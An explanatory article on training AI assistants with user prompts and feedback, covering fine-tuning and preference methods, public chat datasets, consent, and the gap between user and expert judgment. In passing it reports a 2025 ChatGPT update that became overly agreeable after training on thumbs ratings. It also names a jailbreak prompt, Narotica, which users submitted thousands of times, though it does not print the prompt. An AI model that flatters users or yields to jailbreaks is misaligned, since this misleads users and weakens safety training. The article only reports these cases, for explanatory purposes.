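# Training AI assistants on instructions and feedback from users: benefits, filtering and risks

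## What is user-generated training data?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write by predicting text. In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on requests, good answers to those requests, and judgments of its own answers.

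User-generated training data comes from people who use a product, volunteer for a project or post on a forum. Staff, hired labelers, experts and, increasingly, AI models supply other parts of the training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training information: the public internet, third-party partners, and whatever "our users, human trainers, and researchers provide or generate". User-generated data falls under at least two of these, because the public internet includes forum posts.

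### What people supply, and who they are

People supply instructions, example answers and feedback. An instruction, or prompt, is a request to an assistant. An example answer is a text the model should learn to imitate. Feedback is any sign that an answer was good or bad, or better or worse than another. It is explicit when someone gives a judgment on purpose, for instance by pressing a thumbs-down button, and implicit when developers infer the judgment from what the person does next, such as rephrasing the question or saying thanks.

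| | Instructions | Example answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a product | Whatever they type to get something done | Corrections and rewritten passages | Thumbs, choices between two answers, follow-up messages |
| Volunteers in an open project | Prompts they write for the project | Answers they write for the project | Ratings and rankings |
| Authors of forum posts | Questions to other people | Replies | Votes and comments |

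These groups write for different purposes. Volunteers know that their text will train a model and try to write text that suits that purpose. Chatbot users want an answer, such as a recipe. Forum authors were writing for other people, perhaps years before chatbots existed.

A single chat can yield both example answers and feedback. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that collected both, a small-talk program called a self-feeding chatbot. A second model estimated from the user's latest message whether the user was satisfied. When the estimate was above a threshold, the system saved that message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. When it was below, the bot replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the user's response as feedback, which the chatbot then learned to predict.

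The researchers tested how often the bot picked the right reply from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples it scored 30.3%, and adding 60,000 harvested examples of each type raised that to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the same addition raised the score by only 1.6 points. Training on the bot's own replies lowered its score, even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have satisfied the user (from 30.3% to 22.7%). The users were paid crowdworkers, so the experiment only approximates a public product. However, Hancock and colleagues did not filter out typing errors or misunderstood instructions.

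### One conversation, from log to model

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter to a landlord, and the new version leaves out the date the boiler broke. The user presses thumbs-down and types, "You dropped the date."

Whether this exchange can be used for training depends first on the account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but leaves out temporary chats and, by default, business customers' data. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, as with the thumbs-down here, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including the letter.

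Developers then select which prompts to use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest published account of this step, for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one user, and filtered out personal information. They also kept all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that the test measured performance on requests from users whose prompts were not in the training data.

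*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. For the landlord letter, the ideal response would be a short version that includes the date. The user's instruction would stay the same, but this letter would replace the failed one.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as one of these signals. OpenAI added them in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become overly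 agreeable.

A candidate model then goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. If it passes, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the existing model. Users' reactions can therefore influence both how the model is trained and whether it is released.

When the new model is released, the cycle starts again, and people react to its mistakes. To measure the benefit of this fresh feedback, Hancock and colleagues compared a bot that collected 40,000 pieces of feedback in one go with a bot that they retrained halfway through. The retrained bot scored 0.4 points higher, a small but statistically significant gain.

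### How example answers act on the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an example answer y to an instruction x gives p(y | x), the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. SFT minimizes the loss

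−log p(y | x),

which is the same as raising the probability of the example. If the model gave some token of the example a probability of 20% and training lifts it to 50%, the loss on that token falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

The formula has no term for quality. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce wrong examples as well as right ones, and no number of examples shows it which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half its answers on the subject, which is roughly what it would do if it imitated the public faithfully.

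### How feedback acts on the model

Preference feedback supplies the missing comparison. The classic way to use it goes through a reward model, a second model that reads an instruction and an answer and outputs a score, r. Developers fit the scores to people's choices with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point more than B, the prediction rises to about 73%, and with a gap of 2 points it is about 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_A − r_B) over all pairs in which someone chose A. This loss is 0.31 when A scores 1 point more than B and 1.31 when A scores 1 point less, so training adjusts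 the scores most for pairs in the wrong order.

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Reward models trained on such data predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied it 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers whose rankings were not in the training data 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

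Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole procedure of fitting a reward model and then training the assistant to score well on it. The assistant does not chase the score without limit. Let q be a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually just after SFT. Training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p, q).

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from those of the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty matters because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those people judged. RLHF works, but it is slow and can be unstable because the model has to keep writing new answers throughout training.

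Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to x, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and when both answers respond to the same instruction, Z(x) is the same in both and cancels. With A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, what remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the assistant's own probabilities:

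−log σ( β log [p(A | x) / q(A | x)] − β log [p(B | x) / q(B | x)] ).

Minimizing the DPO loss makes A more likely relative to B, with the largest updates on pairs the model currently orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training. The cancellation is also why DPO needs pairs. The tenant rated only one letter, so there is nothing to subtract.

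### Learning from a lone thumbs-down

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) removes the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the account that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO each training example is one instruction, one answer and one label, good or bad. Three quantities go into the loss:

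- r = log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)], which is positive if training has made this answer more likely than it was in the frozen copy and negative if less;
- z₀ = KL(p, q), the reference point, which is the average of that same log ratio over the answers the current model would write;
- v, the value of the example, which is λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one.

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. The goal of training is to raise good answers above the reference point and push bad ones below it. β controls how quickly the benefit levels off, and the two λ weights set how much each kind of label counts.

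For the bad letter, with both weights at 1, β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, r is 0 before training, v is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If training lowers r to −10, v rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.27. An r of −10 makes the whole letter about 22,000 times less likely, but cutting the probability of each of its 200 tokens by only 5% is enough to do this.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data already fits this format. It tends to have far more labels of one kind, but the weights can correct for that. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weight on good examples (λ_D) between 10 and 15 and the weight on bad ones (λ_U) at 1. In one test they discarded 90% of the good examples, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still beat its DPO counterpart. The loss also flattens at both extremes, so an example that contradicts the model very strongly has almost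 no effect. This protects against mislabeled answers, which any public feedback button will collect, but it also means KTO may ignore a correct label on a hard question.

The evidence for using KTO on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is indirect. The main experiments took existing datasets of paired preferences and split each pair into one good and one bad example. A fairer test used data from OpenAssistant, an open project whose volunteers wrote and ranked answers, and kept only one answer per instruction. KTO still outperformed DPO, with 72% less data. Neither setup includes ratings that app users gave by accident or because of their mood. Researchers have continued to use KTO nonetheless. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, adapts it to make reasoning models more factual.

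### From experiment to routine

In 2019 the self-feeding chatbot was a laboratory demonstration. InstructGPT involved customers, but only as a source of instructions; about 40 hired contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the outputs. Labelers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that by January 2022 it was the default on OpenAI's paid service for developers. ChatGPT followed late that year and brought in consumer conversations on a much larger scale. It was unclear how OpenAI used them, and Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, could only guess whether chats went into training as raw text or served as prompts for labelers. Anthropic at first trained on consumer chats only if users opted in; Wheeler (2025),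 in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, dates the switch to opt-out to September 2025. That month King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, reported that six large American developers, including Anthropic, all appeared to train on chats by default. They date the policies they read to May 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Wheeler's chronology for Anthropic, but their description fits the company's terms from September on. By July 2026 developers were disclosing the practice on a form. Anthropic answers "Yes" to the question about user interactions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google lists chats with its Gemini apps as training data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Neither summary gives the share of training data that comes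 from users.

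## Why learn from users instead of experts?

Developers could avoid most of the trouble with user-generated data by paying people to write the requests and example answers and to make the judgments. Some have come close. For Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, hired annotators wrote prompts and then chose between two answers (*Llama 2*, 2023). *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for turning to the public instead: annotators are expensive and limited in number, people who choose to use a system should supply data closer to what they want than tasks that researchers invent, and a system in public use can keep improving.

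### Requests that match real use

InstructGPT is still the clearest test of the argument about requests. Ouyang and colleagues could not begin with customers' prompts, because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 instructions, so labelers wrote the first batch. Some of these prompts were tasks the labelers made up, some combined an instruction with sample questions and answers, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's service. OpenAI then put an early model trained on labelers' answers into the Playground, a web page where customers could try models, and the researchers began collecting the prompts customers typed there. A recurring notice told customers that OpenAI might train on their prompts. Customers eventually supplied some of the 13,000 prompts for which labelers wrote answers, some of the 33,000 for which labelers ranked outputs,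 and all 31,000 used for reinforcement learning.

These prompts were very different from the tasks in academic datasets. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which academics favor because a program can score the answers. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two academic collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both versions served customers less well than a model fine-tuned only on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by labelers. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons against that model, and the T0 version won 26.8%.

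The comparison has two weaknesses. The test prompts came from the same service as most of the training prompts, though from different customers, and the datasets differed in their answers as well as their requests. The data also came from a narrow group of users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that it had started with its own employees, and over 96% of the data was in English.

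Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*. They put a chatbot into a free fantasy role-playing game and compared the players' lines, as training data, with dialogue that paid crowdworkers had written for the same fantasy world. In the test, the bot had to pick the right reply from 20. With equal amounts of training data, it scored 83.6% on players' conversations after training on players' lines and 80.6% after training on crowdworkers' dialogue. A mixture of the two did best, at 87.2%.

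Data from users helps most with users like them. Players and crowdworkers talked about different things. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers did and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, while crowdworkers talked more about crops and harvests. Two rounds of player data raised accuracy by 6 points on players' conversations but by about 1 point or less on crowdworkers'.

Developers can now also have a model write the requests. In *ALMA* (2024), researchers grew 5,000 seed prompts into 100 million by repeatedly showing a model a few prompts and having it write another. Sampling these at random would have overemphasized common requests, so they sorted the prompts into a million clusters and sampled across them. This method is cheap, but someone still has to collect the seeds, and it is hard to know what the model leaves out. Real conversations are varied. In *The Era of Real-World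 Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a wider range of requests in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, than in two annotated datasets.

### Users know what they meant

A user who types "make this shorter" knows how short the text should be, who it is for and why it needs cutting, but a reviewer has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labelers might misread what a customer intended because they saw the prompt without its context.

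Two results from 2026 suggest that this private knowledge matters. In *ExPerT*, 16 people, nearly all from chemistry and computer science, rated new answers to questions they had asked earlier. Answers tailored to their self-reported expertise averaged 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for answers that ignored it. The sample is tiny and no outside expert rated the same answers, so the result shows only that askers notice when an answer fits their expertise.

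Users also differ in taste. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated what people value from about 128,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Most people like tables, for example, but 42% prefer an answer without one, and 46% dislike emoji. The researchers then simulated a service that picks one of ten models' answers. Choosing for the average user beat the best single model 54% of the time, and choosing for the particular user raised that to 65%. The 65% is a ceiling because the simulated service knew each user's tastes exactly. The researchers also collected no new votes to check the result. Still, a reviewer working from a general guideline could not have told these users apart.

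A single click can be an unreliable sign of what a user prefers, even when the user knows what they want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated a set of comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. Strong preferences were more consistent (73.9%) than slight ones (58.6%).

### Supply, price and change

Jin and colleagues point out that expert annotation is limited by the labeling budget, while user data grows as people use the assistant. In the fantasy game, training on players' lines raised the share of players who went on to another round by 1.3 percentage points, so the better model also brought in more data. Over 13,000 people played, compared with 1,052 crowdworkers for the earlier dataset. Shuster and colleagues paid only for advertisements, which cost about a fifth as much per line as crowdworkers. Players' lines were also more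 useful, so matching the accuracy of a model trained on the whole crowdworker dataset cost less than an eighth as much.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and users rate 1% of them, which gives 100,000 ratings a day. To buy as many, the developer would have to pay reviewers by the hour. Crowdworkers who compared two messages for *I understand your perspective* (2026) earned £12 an hour, or about $15 at the paper's exchange rate. For work in law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed typical hourly rates from $24 on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying in early December 2026. Some lawyers could get more, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The times per rating below are guesses.

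| Reviewer | Pay per hour | Time per rating | Cost per rating | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $15 | 3 minutes | $0.75 | $75,000 |
| Professional | $24 to $300 | 15 minutes | $6 to $75 | $600,000 to $7.5 million |
| Top-paid lawyer | $400 | 15 minutes | $100 | $10 million |

The crowdworkers would cost about $27 million a year, which a large developer could afford. The lawyers would cost $3.65 billion, although some questions, such as those about recipes, don't need a lawyer. Users' ratings are not entirely free, because someone has to sort them. Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers check messages the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and the crowdworkers judged 31% of them to be of poor quality.

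Data from users also keeps up with changing needs, since people ask about a new tax form as soon as they have to fill it in. This is probably the weakest argument for learning from users, because developers can buy fresh judgments as often as they like. Meta, for example, collected annotations for Llama 2 in weekly batches. But hired annotators cannot see for themselves when the public starts asking about something new.

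All these benefits go to whoever runs the product. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in *The future of open human feedback* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025), object that the leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves. They propose a shared public pool and look to open-source software, peer production and citizen science for ways to run it. The pool would be built around specialized models for particular communities. People would give feedback to improve a model they used themselves, and that feedback would also go into the pool. This would give smaller developers and outside researchers access to users' judgments, but it would not make those judgments more expert.

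### What users cannot judge

People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to grade the one they get. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about spyware, hijacked accounts and other ways people use technology to abuse their partners. Experts found that 81% of four chatbots' answers were inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. One model, for instance, recommended using a VPN against spyware on a phone, which does not help. The researchers then asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse how easily they could act on the answers. These people rated the answers that the experts considered flawed no differently from the ones that the experts considered perfect.

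The survivors were not necessarily mistaken, because advice can be easy to follow and still wrong. Some of them also noticed that answers ignored the danger of provoking the abuser. But training on their ratings would have rewarded the flawed answers as much as the good ones.

Experts and the public can disagree outright about literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers with graduate training and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors. In 10,920 blind comparisons, 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers judged the results. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favor humans), while general readers preferred the AI writing (1.82). *Can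 Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split, with experts choosing the human writing 82.7% of the time and lay readers 44.0%. The lay readers often explained their choices by saying that a text flowed well or was easy to follow.

The experts were not necessarily right. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the trained readers had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own, and they may have favored the habits they had been taught. The gap between the two groups also narrowed once the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI's writing, with estimated probabilities of 58% for trained readers and 70% for the others.

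The medical evidence is mixed. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* cites a comparison in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers about sleep more helpful than specialists' answers, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which had only 10 laypeople and 5 physicians, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but trusted Gemini's answers more when they were more accurate. By contrast, participants in *But it sounded confident* generally trusted accurate medical advice and often spotted inaccurate advice. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated AI answers above therapists' answers.

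The Arena votes may explain some of this. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model grade every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. A typical voter chose an answer graded 7 over an otherwise similar one graded 3 in 73% of cases, but chose a 10 over a 7 in only 57%. An answer that was one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. About 16% of users appeared to give accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. People seem better at spotting a bad answer than at telling a good one from an excellent one, though errors by the AI grader could account for part of the pattern. If the pattern is real, users' votes will become a weaker signal of accuracy as models improve. In this sample, from 2024 and 2025, 40% of the answers already had a perfect grade.

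### No shared standard, and no say for others

General readers in the literary study agreed on quality only slightly more than chance would predict. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. Because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading scheme, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) asked visitors to compare two answers instead of scoring each one.

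Experts do not always agree either. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had three experts each make 1,050 judgments about empathy in conversations, and it warns against treating such labels as ground truth. Screening labelers also does not guarantee agreement. OpenAI hired some labelers for InstructGPT without a screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, somewhat more often than those who had passed the test.

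Pooling people's judgments can make up for a lot of individual error. If nine people are each right 70% of the time, and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns hate speech on TikTok, an expert agreed with the majority of German-speaking crowdworkers on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. Chat feedback seldom allows a majority vote, because usually only one person sees each answer. A reward model does average feedback over many similar prompts, but averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person, so it won't correct a fluent mistake that fools most people.

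Users also judge an answer by what it does for them, though it may harm someone else. Prakash and colleagues sampled 193 questions and flagged 54 as possibly coming from abusers. One person in their collection wanted spyware that works on a recent iPhone. That person would presumably have given a good recommendation a thumbs-up, and the phone's owner would have had no say in the rating.

Hired reviewers can speak for such people if the developer tells them to. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs. But during training it had them put helpfulness to the user first, and it asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

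### How far 1,000 examples can go

Developers would have little need to learn from users if a small dataset made by experts were enough. The best-known evidence that it is enough comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference tuning. Crowdworkers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style.

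LIMA is weak evidence against user-generated data, though, because 750 of its 1,000 examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from an academic collection, but they used their expertise mostly to select examples. They kept Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, dropped those written in the first person, and picked Reddit posts by hand because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. In a test with a smaller model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Repeatedly doubling the number of examples had much less effect.

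Later work supports a narrower conclusion, that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can teach a model an assistant's style but not all of its skills. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that performance on standard tests keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. A handful of examples was enough to set the style, but mathematics and multi-step reasoning improved considerably with more.

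### Competition from models and automatic checks

AI models are now an alternative to both users and experts as judges. Even in 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers' choices 78% of the time, while crowdworkers agreed with one another 82% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which used 300 prompts, agreement was nearly 80% among people and about 80% to 90% between people and models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models and crowdworkers with more careful human coders on text-labeling tasks. The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and the crowdworkers did consistently worse.

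On this evidence, paid crowdworkers are the easiest group to replace with models. Models are a poorer substitute for users, because predicting what most people would choose does not show what a particular user meant. Models also agree with one another more than 90% of the time in *TaP*, and some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

When a program can check the result, as it can by running code, a model can learn by trial and error without a person judging its work. Advertising copy and financial analysis have no such test. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for what counts as a good answer in such work. Experts who used to grade answers one at a time now write criteria that are used to grade thousands.

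### Users ask, reviewers judge

The case for learning from users is strongest for requests and weakest for judgments of difficult answers, and many projects take requests from users but have other people judge the answers. InstructGPT did this in 2022. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 222 answers from each of four chatbots to questions that patients had asked. A contractor interviewed by 凤凰网 scored real users' chats on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. According to *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating and criticizing answers to real ChatGPT users in a program of the same name.

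When labelers judge responses in place of users, the training data loses what users know about their own intentions. For example, someone grading an English lesson cannot ask the learner whether the correction made sense. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer what each customer wanted and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. The requests that most needed the user's own judgment were therefore the most likely to be left out of the data.

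## What do users' instructions contain, and are they good training data?

Companies that run popular assistants rarely publish what their users type, so outside researchers and developers of open models depend on a few public collections.

### Where the collections come from

ShareGPT was a browser plugin for sharing conversations with ChatGPT. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the plugin gathered over 400,000 conversations, about 90,000 of which became a public dataset before its API shut down. Users had to click a button to share each conversation, so the dataset probably leans toward chats that went well or seemed funny. Users who shared a chat also didn't necessarily agree to let someone train a model on it.

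Consent is clearer when people write specifically to provide training data. In OpenAssistant, about 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation. Aya's volunteers wrote about 200,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, many more than OpenAssistant covered. But volunteers have to think of something to ask, and their prompts are short. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left OpenAssistant out of their own collection because its conversations are between people.

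Researchers built two larger collections by giving people free access to models in exchange for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, recorded on Chatbot Arena and on a demonstration site for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that the dataset has little metadata, which makes it hard to follow a user over time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M's users came mainly to evaluate models, so their prompts are shorter than WildChat's and include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

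To collect the conversations in *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where people host AI demonstrations. GPT-3.5 answered about three-quarters of the conversations and GPT-4 the rest. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a pop-up that their conversations could be published. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced IP addresses with codes. They warn that the site attracts people who work in IT, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity may have encouraged requests people would not make elsewhere.

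The first release of WildChat covers April 2023 to May 2024. A later release runs to July 2025 and includes 122,921 conversations with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Its full version has 4,743,336 conversations, according to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*. That count excludes about 61,000 conversations that a filter flagged for sexual content involving minors. Researchers must apply for access to the full version. A version without toxic content has 3,199,860 conversations, according to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*.

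ShareLM combines a pool of existing collections, including WildChat and Chatbot Arena data, with a browser plugin that adds new conversations. In 2024 the pool held over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. The plugin records chats automatically but waits 24 hours before uploading them, so that users can delete any they want to keep private. The plugin avoids some of ShareGPT's problems, but it did not work with closed models such as ChatGPT, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that it had few users.

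People who post on question-and-answer forums never saw a consent form for AI training. Their posts supply answers as well as questions, as in LIMA's examples from Stack Exchange. Developers also rework the posts into other formats. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a trial of one such dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards, late in pretraining. Adding it raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on grade-school mathematics from 22.4 to 21.2.

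Zhao and colleagues compared the first release of WildChat with three of the other collections. They counted IP addresses to estimate how many users it had.

| | ShareGPT | OpenAssistant | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 46,283 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Users | Unknown | 13,500 | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Languages | 41 | 11 | 65 | 68 |
| Share of turns in English | 92% | 56% | 78% | 53% |
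| Average length of a prompt, in tokens | 94 | 33 | 70 | 296 |
| User turns that OpenAI's filter flagged | 0.16% | 0.53% | 3.08% | 6.05% |

### What people ask for

Most WildChat conversations involve writing. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, a classifier labelled 61.9% of the English ones as creative writing or help with writing, 13.6% as analysis or explaining decisions, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual questions and 6.1% as mathematics. InstructGPT's prompts had a similar share of open-ended writing and brainstorming.

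Many requests are unclear. One user typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which could be a request for advice, a checklist or a story. Other users switch languages within a message or change the subject halfway through. About 41% of conversations have more than one exchange, and 3.7% have more than ten. Prompts average 296 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,609, so a small number of very long messages, probably with pasted documents, must account for much of that average.

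Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tested how typical these users are by comparing WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used either service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot isn't a neutral baseline either, because it was part of a search engine and presumably drew people who wanted to look something up. Still, training only on WildChat would give a model many examples of creative writing and very few about travel.

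Users' instructions also contain a lot of sexual content. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of WildChat's user turns as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7%. When Zhao and colleagues checked turns that only one detector had flagged, they found that most were toxic, so a developer who relies on a single detector will miss many. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's detector flagged. In WildChat's later release, the version without toxic content is about a third smaller than the full one, but that figure isn't comparable with the 10.5% because it counts whole conversations and also takes the chatbot's replies into account.

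### One request, 145,547 times

Some of WildChat is near-duplicate text. Users copied from social media jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. One, called Narotica, was submitted 3,903 times by 211 users and produced a toxic answer 62% of the time.

Programs contributed far more duplicates than people did. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if it shared its first 500 characters with at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of the 3.2 million in the later release, and the ten most common templates account for over 15%. The largest, with 200,698 conversations, is a prompt for the model to play a character named Zexy in a group chat for an online game. Others are used to extract financial terms from text, check whether a passage is a job advertisement, or generate synthetic data (44,020 conversations). Apparently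 people had connected software to the free chatbot to avoid paying for OpenAI's API.

The second-largest template, which asks ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, accounts for 145,547 conversations, or 4.55% of the collection. Most of the big templates appear in sudden bursts after September 2024, so researchers can avoid them by using only earlier data, as Hicke and Tomlinson did. The Midjourney template was already common before then, so it has to be removed separately. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, showed it as a distinct cluster in the first million conversations. It also showed a cluster of chemistry conversations in another dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Jin and colleagues excluded Midjourney instructions before training on WildChat. After a hundred thousand copies of a request, another copy teaches a model almost nothing new but takes up as much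 of the training as an unfamiliar request.

Prompts can also be repetitive without having identical openings. In one intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, drawn partly from WildChat, the Olmo 3 team found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, 1,243 of Monika, 1,076 of Sayori and 957 of Yuri, all characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. The team limited each character to ten appearances.

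### Training on the raw logs: Vicuna and WildLlama

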